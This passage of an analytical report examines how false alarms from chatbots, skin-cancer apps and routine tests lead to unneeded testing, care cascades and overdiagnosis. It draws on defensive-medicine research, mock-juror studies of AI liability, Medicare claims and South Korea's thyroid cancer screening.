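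The influence of payment is harder to assess because doctors judge themselves and their colleagues differently. Only 5% of the doctors in the PerryUndem survey called the fee-for-service system a major reason for their own unneeded orders. In *Overtreatment in the United States*, 70.8% said that physicians are more likely to perform unnecessary procedures when they profit from them. Both could be true, since an operation earns a surgeon far more than a blood count earns a family doctor. A doctor who sends blood to an outside laboratory may earn nothing from the test, though a follow-up appointment like Owen's can bring in another fee. Payment is probably a minor influence on the first cheap test after a false alarm, but it is likely to matter more later, when specialists decide on scans and procedures.

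### Fear of a lawsuit

Doctors most often say they order unneeded tests because they fear being sued. This was a major reason for 52% of the PerryUndem respondents, compared with 28% for patients' insistence. In *Overtreatment in the United States*, 84.7% of respondents cited fear of being sued as a cause of overtreatment, compared with 59.0% for pressure from patients.

The best-known national estimate is more modest. Michelle Mello and colleagues estimated that defensive medicine cost the United States $45.6 billion in 2008, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Medical liability costs in U.S. pegged at 2.4 percent* (2010). That was about 2% of health spending and most of the $55.6 billion total cost of medical liability. McKnight's reports their warning that the defensive medicine figures in particular rested on "substantial assumptions and extrapolations".

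A more direct way to measure defensive medicine is to compare patients who can sue with similar patients who can't. The US military's rules happen to allow this comparison. Active-duty service members can't sue for malpractice if military doctors treat them on a base, but they can if a civilian hospital treats them. Their families and retired service members can sue in either place. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes how the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these rules to make this comparison, with records from 2003 to 2013 covering nearly 12 million people.

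Frakes and Gruber measured the gap between on-base and off-base care for active-duty patients. To separate the effect of the law from other differences between the hospitals, they compared this with the gap among families and retirees, who could sue in both places. They also looked at what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients had to go to hospitals where they could sue. By both methods, spending on inpatients who couldn't sue was about 5% lower. Their diagnostic testing was 22% lower. Deaths and readmissions showed no sign of worse care, although Frakes and Gruber call their evidence only "suggestive" in the published paper, *Defensive Medicine* (2019).

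The 22% figure is more relevant because false alarms lead first to tests. But it comes from hospital inpatients, who are much sicker than someone with a sore throat. Service members are also healthier than other patients, and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary. The figure still suggests that fear of lawsuits can increase testing even when doctors are on a salary and earn nothing extra for it.

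### Why doctors' own estimates are higher

In surveys, doctors estimate that about a quarter to more than a third of all health spending is defensive. That is many times the estimate by Mello and colleagues and much more than the 5% difference in the military comparison.

Much of the gap comes from orders that are only partly defensive. *Measuring defensive medicine costs on three hospital services* (Medical Xpress, 2014) describes a study in which 36 hospital doctors rated how defensive each of their own 4,215 orders was, and rated 28% as at least partly defensive. When each order's cost was weighted by how defensive it was, these orders accounted for 13% of costs. Completely defensive orders accounted for 2.9%. Similar ratings by primary care doctors have put the overall defensive share of costs lower, at about 3%.

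Suppose a doctor orders a scan partly because the patient is worried, partly because the diagnosis is uncertain and partly to avoid a lawsuit. A survey may count the whole scan as defensive. But the doctor might well order it even if the patient couldn't sue, in which case a comparison like the military one wouldn't count it.

Fear of lawsuits is also a comfortable explanation. AcademyHealth, an American health research organisation, points out that calling an order defensive gets the doctor "off the hook" for overusing care. It is easier for a doctor to blame lawyers than to admit to ordering a test to avoid an argument. Few doctors can know what share of national spending is defensive, so they probably extrapolate from the cases that annoyed them most.

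The comparisons could also understate defensive medicine. The military doctors who were immune from lawsuits by service members also treated families who could sue, and they may not have changed their habits between patients. Immunity from lawsuits also doesn't protect a doctor from complaints, a damaged reputation or guilt. Defensive medicine in the broad sense, which includes avoiding blame, is therefore probably larger than the military estimates, but far below a third of spending.

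### Whether it is riskier to ignore an AI's alarm

Owen's doctor might look worse in court for missing a case of strep if Owen's record shows that an AI suggested it and the doctor didn't test for it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment on a similar question, in which more than 1,300 members of the public played jurors in a malpractice case. In one version, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the description didn't mention AI, just over 56% of the jurors sided with the patient. That fell to 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

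Jurors were more lenient once they knew the AI made mistakes. When both had missed the bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third if they were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right unless told otherwise.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up by the same group, in which 282 mock jurors read about the same missed bleed, which the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The 53% is close to the 56% from the first experiment without any AI, so evidence of independent judgement may remove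 most of the penalty. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that radiologists will instead learn not to disagree with AI, and that patients will face follow-up tests and anxiety as a result.

A chatbot's alarm is based only on what the patient has told it, whereas the hospital's AI had analyzed the same scan as the radiologist. Jurors may therefore give the chatbot's alarm less weight. The doctor may also never hear about it, since patients often don't mention such alarms, although a lawyer could still produce the conversation later.

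It also matters whether the AI's advice agrees with normal practice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient was harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts. The case concerned the dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, and participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 (not at all) to 7.

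When the AI recommended standard care, American participants rated doctors who accepted the advice 5.45 on average and doctors who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended nonstandard care, the averages were 5.16 and 5.03, too close to count as a difference. German doctors and members of the German public also penalised doctors for rejecting standard advice but not for rejecting nonstandard advice.

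A strep test is not standard care for someone with a cough and a runny nose, so on this evidence Owen's doctor could decline it without looking worse for ignoring a chatbot. The result is only partly reassuring, because doctors got no extra credit for following the guidelines when the AI disagreed with them. It would be less reassuring if the guidelines also supported the test the chatbot recommended, because the patient's lawyer could then cite both.

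None of these experiments involved a patient who had consulted an AI at home. A simple one would give jurors the same missed diagnosis and vary only what the patient is recorded as mentioning: a chatbot's warning, a web article, a relative's worry, or nothing. The chatbot's warning might influence jurors no more than the relative's worry. Any specific warning could hurt the doctor's defense, because a missed disease looks obvious once everyone knows it was there. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who argued in the 1990s that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray, it is hard to persuade jurors that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

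The legal effect is also easy to exaggerate. False alarms don't lead to lawsuits over missed disease, so the jurors' penalty applies only when the alarm was right. In the doctor's formula, the penalty raises M, but M is multiplied by p, which is small. Going from 56% to 75% of jurors is an increase of about a third. If a patient has a 0.5% chance of disease and few missed diagnoses end up in court, that increase adds very little to the doctor's legal risk.

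But doctors respond to the risk they perceive. In the interviews behind *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one doctor worried about how a written record of accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation could affect liability. All ten doctors quoted feared that relying too heavily on AI could amount to negligence. They were discussing software for doctors, but a doctor who fears liability whether they follow an AI or overrule it may well see a test as the safest choice.

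### When the AI says there is no strep

Clinicians sometimes order more tests even when the AI's answer is reassuring. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) showed 121 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with sore throats and a photograph of each throat. For the first four patients, the clinicians also saw the Centor score, a familiar checklist that estimates the chance of strep from age and symptoms. For the next four, they saw a positive or negative prediction that supposedly came from an AI, and one of three kinds of supporting information. The researchers had written the predictions themselves, and all of them were correct.

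When patients didn't have strep, participants using the Centor score recommended a confirmatory test 30% of the time. With the AI's prediction, the rate was 45% if they also saw its accuracy statistics and 51% if they saw which features of the throat had influenced it. With examples of similar throats, it was 40%, not significantly different from 30%. In the two conditions with significantly more testing, participants said they trusted the AI less than the score, even though they agreed with its predictions more often.

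This result calls for caution because each participant saw only two patients without strep under each condition. The patients with AI predictions were also always shown second, and they were different people from those with Centor scores, so some of the extra testing may have happened because their throats looked worse. The AI did raise the share of true strep cases that participants identified from 10% to about 60%.

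Still, the result suggests that a reassuring AI doesn't necessarily prevent a test. If a chatbot told Owen that he almost certainly didn't have strep and he repeated this to his doctor, the doctor might still want a swab because the doctor had no experience with the tool. This could change as AI becomes more familiar. Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, reviewed six studies of AI for clinicians who see patients remotely, including this one, and found none that showed fewer unnecessary referrals. They rated the certainty of the main findings as low or very low.

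### When the patient's alarm is right

Doctors also have good reasons to take alarms seriously. In the trial with actors, requests also led to better care for depression. Kravitz and colleagues defined minimally acceptable care for major depression as an antidepressant, a referral or a follow-up within two weeks. Doctors offered at least one of these to only 56% of the actors who played depressed patients and made no request, compared with 90% of those who asked for a brand and 98% of those who asked about medication in general. A doctor who learnt to ignore requests would give less needless medication to people with adjustment disorder, but would also neglect more people with depression.

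Some AI alarms have probably prevented serious harm. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life*, an NPR report, describes how Bethany Crystal woke from a nap with red spots on her legs. ChatGPT told her she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. Doctors eventually diagnosed immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare disorder in which the immune system destroys platelets. Crystal says she might not have gone to the emergency room in time if ChatGPT had been less insistent. In a less dramatic case from the New York Times report, a woman's doctor later confirmed Microsoft Copilot's reading of her cardiac stress test.

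Stories like these show that chatbots sometimes raise correct alarms, but not how often. People tell others when a chatbot's warning saves their life, but rarely when it leads to an unneeded blood test.

As with the skin app, an alarm means little if many healthy people get the same one. If 1% of patients with a certain complaint have a serious disease, and a chatbot warns 90% of them but also 40% of the others, a warning raises the chance of disease to only 2.2%. If it warned just 5% of the others, the chance would be 15%, and a doctor would be wrong to ignore the warning. Doctors therefore have good reason to be sceptical while chatbots overtriage as much as they do now, but will have less reason if chatbots improve.

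Even the 2.2% counts some information twice, because the doctor usually hears about the same symptoms as the chatbot did. The alarm adds the most information when it leads the patient to mention something that would otherwise not have come up. Crystal's spots were visible to anyone, and ChatGPT added the urgency. When a patient is already in the consulting room, the most useful question is probably what they told the chatbot, since they may have described a symptom that they haven't yet mentioned to the doctor.

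### How often a doubted alarm leads to a test

When a false alarm causes an extra visit, every test at that visit counts towards the cost, including those that the doctor would have ordered for anyone with the same complaint. No study has measured the rate directly, but several come near it:

| Evidence | Situation | Share with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Hospital visits without the chatbot | about 22% |
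| Gomez and colleagues | No strep, familiar score | 30% |
| Gomez and colleagues | No strep, AI prediction | 40–51% |
| PerryUndem | Insistent patient, test known to be unnecessary | 53% |

A central guess of 35% seems reasonable, with a range from 15% to 55%. The low end applies if doctors usually talk patients out of a test, and the high end if patients insist.

For visits that patients had already booked, only the additional tests count. The estimate from Sichuan is 16 additional tests for every 100 patients who use a chatbot first, with a plausible range of 7 to 25. This includes tests prompted by correct alarms, and it comes from a hospital where patients see specialists without first seeing a family doctor.

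These additional tests could outnumber those from extra visits. Suppose 33 of 100 patients in a waiting room have consulted a chatbot, in line with Rodman's estimate, and five of those 33 came only because of a false alarm. At a rate of 35%, those five would account for about two visits with a test. At a rate of 16 per 100, the other 28 would account for four or five more.

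## What follows an unneeded test: further tests, harm and overdiagnosis

Most unneeded tests come back normal, and the only waste is the price of the test and the time it took. But in a few cases out of a hundred, the test sets off a cascade of further tests and treatment. Those few cases can cost more than all the first tests put together, and they account for most of the physical harm.

### How a healthy person gets an abnormal result

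Owen's platelet count was just above the laboratory's upper limit. The usual reference range leaves out 5% of healthy people, including the 2.5% with the highest counts. If one in 1,000 people like Owen has a disease that always raises the count, only about 4% of high counts come from disease.

Panels of tests make this worse. If a panel has 20 independent measurements, and each flags 5% of healthy people, then

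> chance of at least one abnormal result = 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

The average healthy person would have one abnormal result (20 × 5%).

Real panels flag fewer people than that because their measurements are correlated. The haemoglobin level, the red cell count and the proportion of blood made up of red cells all measure much the same thing, so someone who is high on one is usually high on the others. Dehydration concentrates many substances in the blood at once. Rough handling of a sample bursts red cells, which raises potassium and several enzymes together. If all 20 measurements were copies of one another, only 5% of healthy people would have an abnormal result, but each of them would have 20, so the average would still be one per person. Correlation therefore means that fewer people are flagged but each has more flags, and three related flags can be mistaken for three independent pieces of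 evidence.

In the 1960s, American hospitals began running large batteries of blood tests before surgery. According to *Variability and Costs of Low-Value Preoperative Testing for Cataract Surgery*, the many false positives led to "million dollar workups".

Doctors usually respond to a borderline result by repeating the test. This works well when the first value was a temporary fluctuation, as Owen's was, but badly for healthy people whose normal level is just outside the reference range. Their second result will probably be abnormal too, which will seem to confirm a problem they don't have.

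Scans have no equivalent of the 5% rule, but radiologists report what they see, and healthy people have plenty of harmless cysts and lumps. In their survey of American physicians, Ganguli and colleagues cite estimates that up to 52% of imaging and laboratory tests produce incidental findings. Even a much lower rate would give doctors a lot to follow up.

Follow-up rules then determine how far the cascade goes. The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* reports that the American College of Radiology recommended no further evaluation for thyroid lumps found by chance if they were smaller than 1.5 cm, or smaller than 1 cm in patients under 35. A cut-off like this stops many cascades early. But a rule can also prompt follow-up that a doctor would otherwise have skipped, and for many findings doctors know of no rule.

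### What doctors remember

The national survey by Ganguli and colleagues is the broadest evidence on how often cascades happen. In early 2019 they invited 991 American internists (doctors who treat adults) and analysed 376 completed questionnaires. Almost all respondents (99.4%) had seen an incidental finding lead to a cascade. At least once a month, about 31% saw a cascade that found nothing important, while 15% saw one that found something important and treatable.

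Most had also seen cascades do harm:

| Harm to patients | Share of internists who had seen it |
|---|---|
| Psychological harm | 68.4% |
| Burden of treatment | 65.4% |
| Financial burden | 57.5% |
| Physical harm | 15.6% |
| Death | 0.2% |

These are shares of doctors, not patients. An internist who has seen hundreds of cascades and only one distressed patient counts towards the 68.4%. The figure for death probably comes from a single respondent.

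The questions about each doctor's most recent cascade are more useful, because they cover one case per doctor. A third of the doctors (33.7%) said the first test may not have been appropriate, and just over half knew of no guideline for following up the finding. Among those who pursued the finding, 59.1% said it seemed clinically important, 30.8% were concerned about being sued, and 20.1% said the patient had asked. The cascade harmed the patient or the doctor in 86.5% of the cases that found nothing important and in 81.8% of the cases that found something important.

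The survey relies on doctors' memories, and more than half of those invited didn't respond. Ganguli and colleagues point out that doctors may remember emotional cases better, which would exaggerate both the harmful cascades and the life-saving ones. Uneventful cascades, in which a second test is normal and the case is forgotten, are probably more common than the survey suggests.

Doctors may also keep ordering tests because of the cascades they remember. About a third said that a cascade with an important finding had made them more likely to order the same first test again, and nearly as many said that a fruitless one had made them less likely to. If fruitless cascades are at least twice as common, one might expect experience to discourage testing much more than these answers suggest.

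### What insurance records show

The same research group used insurance claims, which don't depend on memory, to follow patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over.

In *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*, Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019) studied 110,183 cataract surgery patients with no known heart disease. Cataract surgery is so minor that a routine electrocardiogram (ECG) beforehand doesn't improve the outcome, but 12,408 of the patients had one. In the next 90 days, 15.9% of those 12,408 had at least one further heart test, treatment or visit to a heart specialist.

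Some of that 15.9% would have happened without the ECG, because older people often see heart specialists anyway. Patients who had no ECG had 37 heart-related events per 100 people, counting new diagnoses, compared with 50 in the ECG group. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, the ECG group had 5 to 11 extra events per 100 people. The lower figure leaves out heart tests that doctors may have ordered to prepare for surgery.

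*Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) then applied the same method to 75,275 healthy people who had a Medicare check-up. Some of them had routine tests that guidelines advise against.

| First test | People with any follow-up event | Extra events per 100 people tested | Extra spending per person tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG before cataract surgery | 15.9% | 5 to 11 | up to $565 |
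| ECG at a check-up | 15.4% | 6 | $10 |
| Urine test at a check-up | 13.8% | 5 | $7 |
| Thyroid blood test at a check-up | 6.4% | none | $0 |

An ECG led to a similar number of extra events in both studies, but the extra spending differed more than fiftyfold, so neither spending figure is safe to use alone.

The $565 cascade estimate is probably too high. Even at generous prices of $1,000 per test, $20,000 per treatment and $50,000 per hospital stay, the extra events would cost only about $225 per patient. Total Medicare spending was also $1,707 higher in the ECG group, three times the cascade estimate. The researchers acknowledge that the patients who had an ECG may have been sicker in ways the claims didn't record.

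The $10 figure is too low because it leaves out hospital stays. Adding their estimated cost brings the total to about $50 for each person who had any of the three check-up tests. The hospital estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −$50 to $132) because only 37 of the 14,017 people tested had a relevant hospital stay. As in the earlier example with the $10,000 operation, a few expensive cases dominate the average.

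To get a probability for the formula, we also have to account for some people having several events. People with any event had about three each in the cataract study and about two in the check-up study. Dividing the extra events by those numbers suggests that 2 to 3 of every 100 people had a cascade because of the test. The rate can also be close to zero, as it was for the thyroid blood test.

A reasonable central guess is therefore a 3% chance of a cascade costing about $1,700, or $50 per person tested, with a range from $10 to $565. If 35% of extra visits lead to a test, the expected cascade cost is about $18 per extra visit. These figures use prices from about 2014 and leave out new prescriptions, complications and anything that happened after 90 days.

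People who consult chatbots are mostly younger than Medicare patients, which should make cascades rarer. In the cataract study, patients aged 75 to 84 had 42% higher odds of a cascade than those aged 66 to 74. But a doctor faced with vague symptoms may order a panel of tests or a scan, and both can produce misleading results in more ways than an ECG can.

### When a cascade finds something serious

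Some of these cascades are worthwhile. In the survey, 59.0% of internists had seen a cascade uncover a cancer, and 36.6% had seen one uncover an acute medical problem. The claims studies couldn't distinguish useful follow-up from waste. In the cataract study, the most common new diagnoses were the same with and without an ECG, so there is no sign that the ECGs revealed much that was unusual.

Even rare early diagnoses could matter a lot, though. Suppose that one unneeded test in 1,000 finds a cancer, and that early treatment gives the patient five more years. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, a value American health economists often use, the benefit is $500 per person tested, ten times the central estimate for the cascade. If the cancer would never have caused trouble, the benefit is zero and the patient has had an unnecessary operation. The estimate can therefore be a net benefit or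 a net cost, depending on how many of the cancers were dangerous.

### How to detect overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis should be counted separately because follow-up tests confirm the diagnosis instead of correcting it, and the patient feels saved, as Owen did in the case where he lost his thyroid.

Population statistics can help reveal overdiagnosis. Suppose doctors start using a scan that finds a cancer earlier. If all the tumours would eventually have caused symptoms, diagnoses will rise at first, because doctors are finding future cases now, and later fall back. Late-stage cancers and deaths should also decline if early treatment works. If the disease is becoming more common, late-stage cancers and deaths should rise along with diagnoses, unless better treatment cancels out the increase. But if diagnoses rise and stay high while late-stage cancers and deaths hardly change, most of the additional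 tumours were probably harmless.

Researchers estimate the number of overdiagnosed cases by subtracting the expected number of diagnoses from the actual number. If the diagnosis rate rises from 10 to 40 per 100,000 with no change in deaths, the excess is 30, or 75% of diagnoses. A study of thyroid cancer in 12 countries, reported in HospiMedica's *Root Cause of Thyroid Cancer Epidemic Due to Overdiagnosis*, estimated that overdiagnosis accounted for about 90% of cases among South Korean women, 70 to 80% among women in the United States, Australia, France and Italy, and about half in Japan, England, Scotland and the Nordic countries. Across the 12 countries, overdiagnosis may have affected more than 470,000 women and 90,000 men over two decades.

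The expected number is the weak point, since nobody knows what would have happened without the scans. Some of the excess may be dangerous cancers found years early, and some may reflect a true increase. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review, considers obesity and environmental exposures as possible causes. Researchers in the United States have also seen large thyroid tumours become more common, which better detection of small ones can't explain. A randomised trial of screening would give a clearer answer, but none so far has confirmed that thyroid cancer screening works.

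### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea is the clearest case, because the rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses was so large and then partly reversed. In 1999 the government began a national cancer screening programme. It didn't include the thyroid, but clinics offered a thyroid ultrasound as an extra for $30 to $50. H. Gilbert Welch, an American physician who co-wrote a 2014 article on the episode, told The ASCO Post that the clinics already had the machines, patients paid out of their own pockets, and clinics earned more from biopsies of the lumps they found. Women often had the scan when they went for breast cancer screening, according to *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer*.

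Thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea rose tenfold, from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012 (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021, *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*). By then the country had the highest rate in the world.

Most of the new cases were small tumours. *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) examined the records of 5,796 patients and found that tumours under 20 mm accounted for 94.4% of the increase between 1999 and 2008. Median tumour size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body hardly increased. The annual economic burden of the disease rose from $257 million in 2000 to $1.7 billion in 2010.

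In *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found that new adult cases rose from 15,943 in 2006 to 44,174 in 2012, while deaths stayed between 300 and 400 a year. In 2012 the richest fifth of adults had 148 diagnoses per 100,000 and the poorest fifth had 85, but the poorest had the higher death rate. Richer people also had more thyroid scans. For lung cancer and stroke, which are much harder to overdiagnose, the rich had fewer cases as well as fewer deaths.

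The death rate fell slightly, from 1.0 per 100,000 adults in 2006–2010 to 0.8 in 2011–2015. Even if screening caused the whole decline, it prevented only about 80 deaths per year. If nine-tenths of the diagnoses were excess, there were more than 400 excess diagnoses for every death prevented.

Surgeons operated on about 93% of the patients. Roughly two-thirds had radical surgery and needed thyroid hormone for life, according to The ASCO Post. Insurance claims for more than 15,000 patients showed that 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, low blood calcium caused by damage to the small glands beside the thyroid, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord, which can make the voice hoarse. Kang and colleagues counted 6,937 patients in 2012 who needed care for one of these complications between a month and a year after surgery, or 19 for every thyroid cancer death that year.

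Small tumours could be watched instead of removed, but a cancer diagnosis makes that hard to accept. When a New York cancer centre offered regular scans as an alternative to surgery, few patients chose them.

In 2014 a group of Korean doctors made a high-profile appeal against thyroid cancer screening in print and on television, according to MDedge's *Thyroid cancer overdiagnosis reaches beyond affluent regions*. New cases dropped from 42,818 in 2013 to 31,923 in 2014 and 25,165 in 2015. Complications fell too, and diagnoses fell most among the rich.

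A 2010 guideline that told doctors not to biopsy most lumps under 0.5 cm may have started the decline in diagnoses, but the warning probably did more to bring the numbers down. Oh and colleagues argue that the warning can't have started the decline because diagnoses peaked in 2012, and they are right about the timing. They point to the guideline instead, and suggest that years of screening may also have left fewer undetected tumours to find. But cases fell by only 3% in 2013, and more than nine-tenths of the drop between 2012 and 2015 came after 2013.

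The reaction to thyroid cancer overdiagnosis in Korea may have gone too far. In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 patient-years rose from 0.76 among people diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. They worry that doctors may be missing dangerous cases.

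We would expect much of that increase if doctors stopped diagnosing harmless cancers, because the remaining patients would be sicker on average. Diagnoses fell by nearly half, which alone could almost double the death rate per patient. The rate more than tripled, but people diagnosed in 2018 had also been followed for a much shorter time, and deaths soon after diagnosis weigh more heavily in a short follow-up. Earlier studies found that thyroid cancer deaths in the whole population continued to decline after diagnoses fell. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence for it is still weak.

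The decline in diagnoses didn't last. *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types* gives 35,440 cases for 2023, about 40% more than in 2015, though a larger and older population accounts for some of the increase.

The Korean figures also give a rough estimate of the risk from one unneeded thyroid ultrasound, which chatbots sometimes recommend. In surveys covering mid-2010 to mid-2012, about 17% of adults said they had had thyroid screening in the past two years, or roughly 3.3 million people a year. If screening found all of the roughly 36,000 excess diagnoses a year, the risk of overdiagnosis was about 1.1% per person screened. If it found 56% of them, which was its share of cases in 2008, the risk was about 0.6%. At the Korean rates of surgery and complications, 1,000 unneeded scans would lead to about 6 to 10 unneeded operations and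 leave roughly one person with hypoparathyroidism. The risk should be lower where doctors leave small lumps alone.

### Worry, bills and other patients' waits

Internists in the national survey reported psychological harm more often than any other harm, but the survey didn't measure how bad the worry was or how long it lasted. Of these internists, 39.3% had been through a cascade as a patient, and 54.1% had seen a family member go through one.

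A small amount of worry adds up if enough people have it. Suppose that one in five people tested spends a month waiting for a repeat test, and that worry lowers their quality of life by 2% during that month. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, that costs about $33 per person tested, compared with the $50 for follow-up care. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an estimate based only on bills could be much too low.

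Patients now often see an abnormal result before anyone has explained it. Ganguli notes that American law has required immediate electronic access to test results for patients since April 2021. A normal repeat test may end the worry, as it presumably did for Owen, but a new diagnosis can stay in the record for life. The cataract study found 1.2 extra heart diagnoses per 100 people who had an ECG.

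The claims studies counted the amount Medicare allowed for each service, including any share the patient paid. They didn't count travel, lost wages or the time of relatives who came along. These burdens matter most for people who can't easily take a day off for a second blood test.

None of these studies measured how much longer other patients waited, but the number of extra appointments gives some idea. At the rates in the cataract study, a million unneeded ECGs would lead to about 14,000 first appointments with heart specialists and up to 29,000 heart ultrasounds. Family doctors lose time too. In the survey, 21.7% of internists said incidental findings led to phone calls with patients at least once a week.

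## Skin cancer apps and smartwatches: cases where the extra care has been counted

Researchers could use insurance records to trace what followed a needless ECG because an ECG has a billing code. They can't do the same for chatbot conversations, which have no code. Skin cancer apps and heart-rhythm watches are easier to study than chatbots because each looks for one kind of problem, and researchers have linked some of their alarms to medical records.

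### The Dutch skin cancer app

In 2019 the Dutch insurer CZ offered 2.2 million adults free use of SkinVision, an app that rates a photograph of a mole or other skin lesion as low or high risk. About 1% of them got at least one rating. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) matched 18,960 of these users to 56,880 customers who hadn't used the app but were similar in age, sex, social class, area, general health and history of skin cancer. It then compared the two groups' insurance claims for the year.

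The app rated 23.5% of the users' 64,128 photographs as high risk. Dermatologists checked every photograph and changed a third of the high-risk ratings to low risk. But users saw the app's rating immediately, and the correction could take up to 48 hours.

During the year, 5.9% of users had a claim for a benign lesion, compared with 1.7% of non-users. For skin cancers and premalignant lesions (abnormal patches that sometimes become cancer), the figures were 6.0% and 4.6%. Per 1,000 users, that is 42 more people with a claim for a benign lesion and 14 more with a claim for a skin cancer or premalignant lesion, or three to one.

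Most of those 42 people probably didn't have anything cut out in hospital. Per 1,000 people, hospital dermatologists removed about 15 more benign lesions from users than from non-users, and 15 more cancers and premalignant lesions. GPs did 41 more biopsies and excisions, but the claims don't show how many of those were for benign lesions.

The 14 additional finds are also worth less than they seem. About a third were premalignant only. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that the app flags actinic keratosis, a premalignant patch with only about a 0.1% risk of becoming cancer. The other two-thirds were cancers, but the claims didn't record their type or stage. Most skin cancers are slow-growing basal cell carcinomas, which rarely kill, so some of these finds may have been overdiagnosis. (Venkatesh and colleagues also wrote that app users had fewer claims for malignant lesions than non-users.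 That was true only of the 4.7% of users with a history of skin cancer or premalignant lesions.)

Dermatology costs were €64.97 per user and €43.09 per non-user, a difference of €21.88. These figures leave out GP appointments, which the insurer's data didn't itemise, and biopsies that GPs did.

Smak Gregoor and colleagues estimated that each additional cancer or premalignant lesion cost €2,567 to find, and attributed €1,843 of that to benign lesions. But their formula also includes the price of the app in the €1,843. Based on the costs per person, benign lesions account for about €730 of the total, the additional cancers and premalignant lesions for about the same, and the app for roughly €1,100. Even an app that made no mistakes would have cost an estimated €1,119 per additional cancer or premalignant lesion found. In an American study, finding one through full-body examinations by a dermatologist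 cost $2,346.

### Whether the app caused the extra care

People who download a skin cancer app may already be worried about a mole, and some of them would have seen a doctor anyway. Matching them with non-users on age and medical history can't remove this difference.

Of the study's 18,960 app users, 11,919 received only low-risk ratings, so the app never raised an alarm for them. These users were no more likely than their matched non-users to have a claim for skin cancer, but they were about twice as likely to have one for a benign lesion (3.5% against 1.7%). Among users with at least one high-risk rating, 9.9% had a claim for a benign lesion, against 1.6% of their matched non-users.

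If worry caused the whole gap of 1.8 percentage points among the low-risk users, and the other users were just as worried to begin with, worry would account for 1.8 of the 4.2 points by which all users exceeded non-users, or over 40%. The alarms would account for the remaining 2.4 points.

The app might also have caused some of the low-risk group's visits. Nearly a fifth of its low-risk ratings were labelled "low risk with symptoms", which may have sent some people to a doctor. Checking their skin for the app could also have led people to notice moles they had missed, though some evidence suggests otherwise. Walter, Pannebakker and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a Skin Self-monitoring Smartphone Application on Time to Physician Consultation*, tested an app that only prompted people to check their skin every month. Among 238 people at increased risk of melanoma, the most dangerous common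 skin cancer, it made no significant difference to how often they saw a doctor about their skin. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### The randomised trial

The same research group then ran a trial with another Dutch insurer, DSW. Of the roughly 226,000 adults invited, 19,009 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly gave three-fifths of them free access to SkinVision and told the rest to see their GP if a lesion worried them. *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT* reports the one-year results. DSW and SkinVision funded the trial.

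| Outcome after one year | App users and matched non-users, 2019 | Offered the app and not offered it, trial |
|---|---|---|
| Claim for a benign lesion | 5.9% and 1.7% | 3.9% and 2.6% |
| Claim for skin cancer | 4.1% and 3.1% | 2.7% and 2.3% |
| Cost per person | €65 and €43 | €63 and €47 |

The increase in benign claims was real, but it was 1.3 percentage points in the trial, much smaller than the 4.2 points in the simple comparison. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the trial counted everyone who was offered the app, including people who never opened it. If a little over half of the people offered the app used it, the trial result would match the 2.4-point increase that remained after adjusting for worry.

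The benefit is less certain. About four more people per 1,000 offered the app were found to have skin cancer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from one fewer to nine more. The ratio of extra benign claims to extra cancers is again about three to one, and could be much higher if the true number of extra cancers is close to zero. At €16 more per person, each extra cancer cost about €4,000 to find. The trial's €16 is a better figure than €21.88 for checking an estimate of the national cost.

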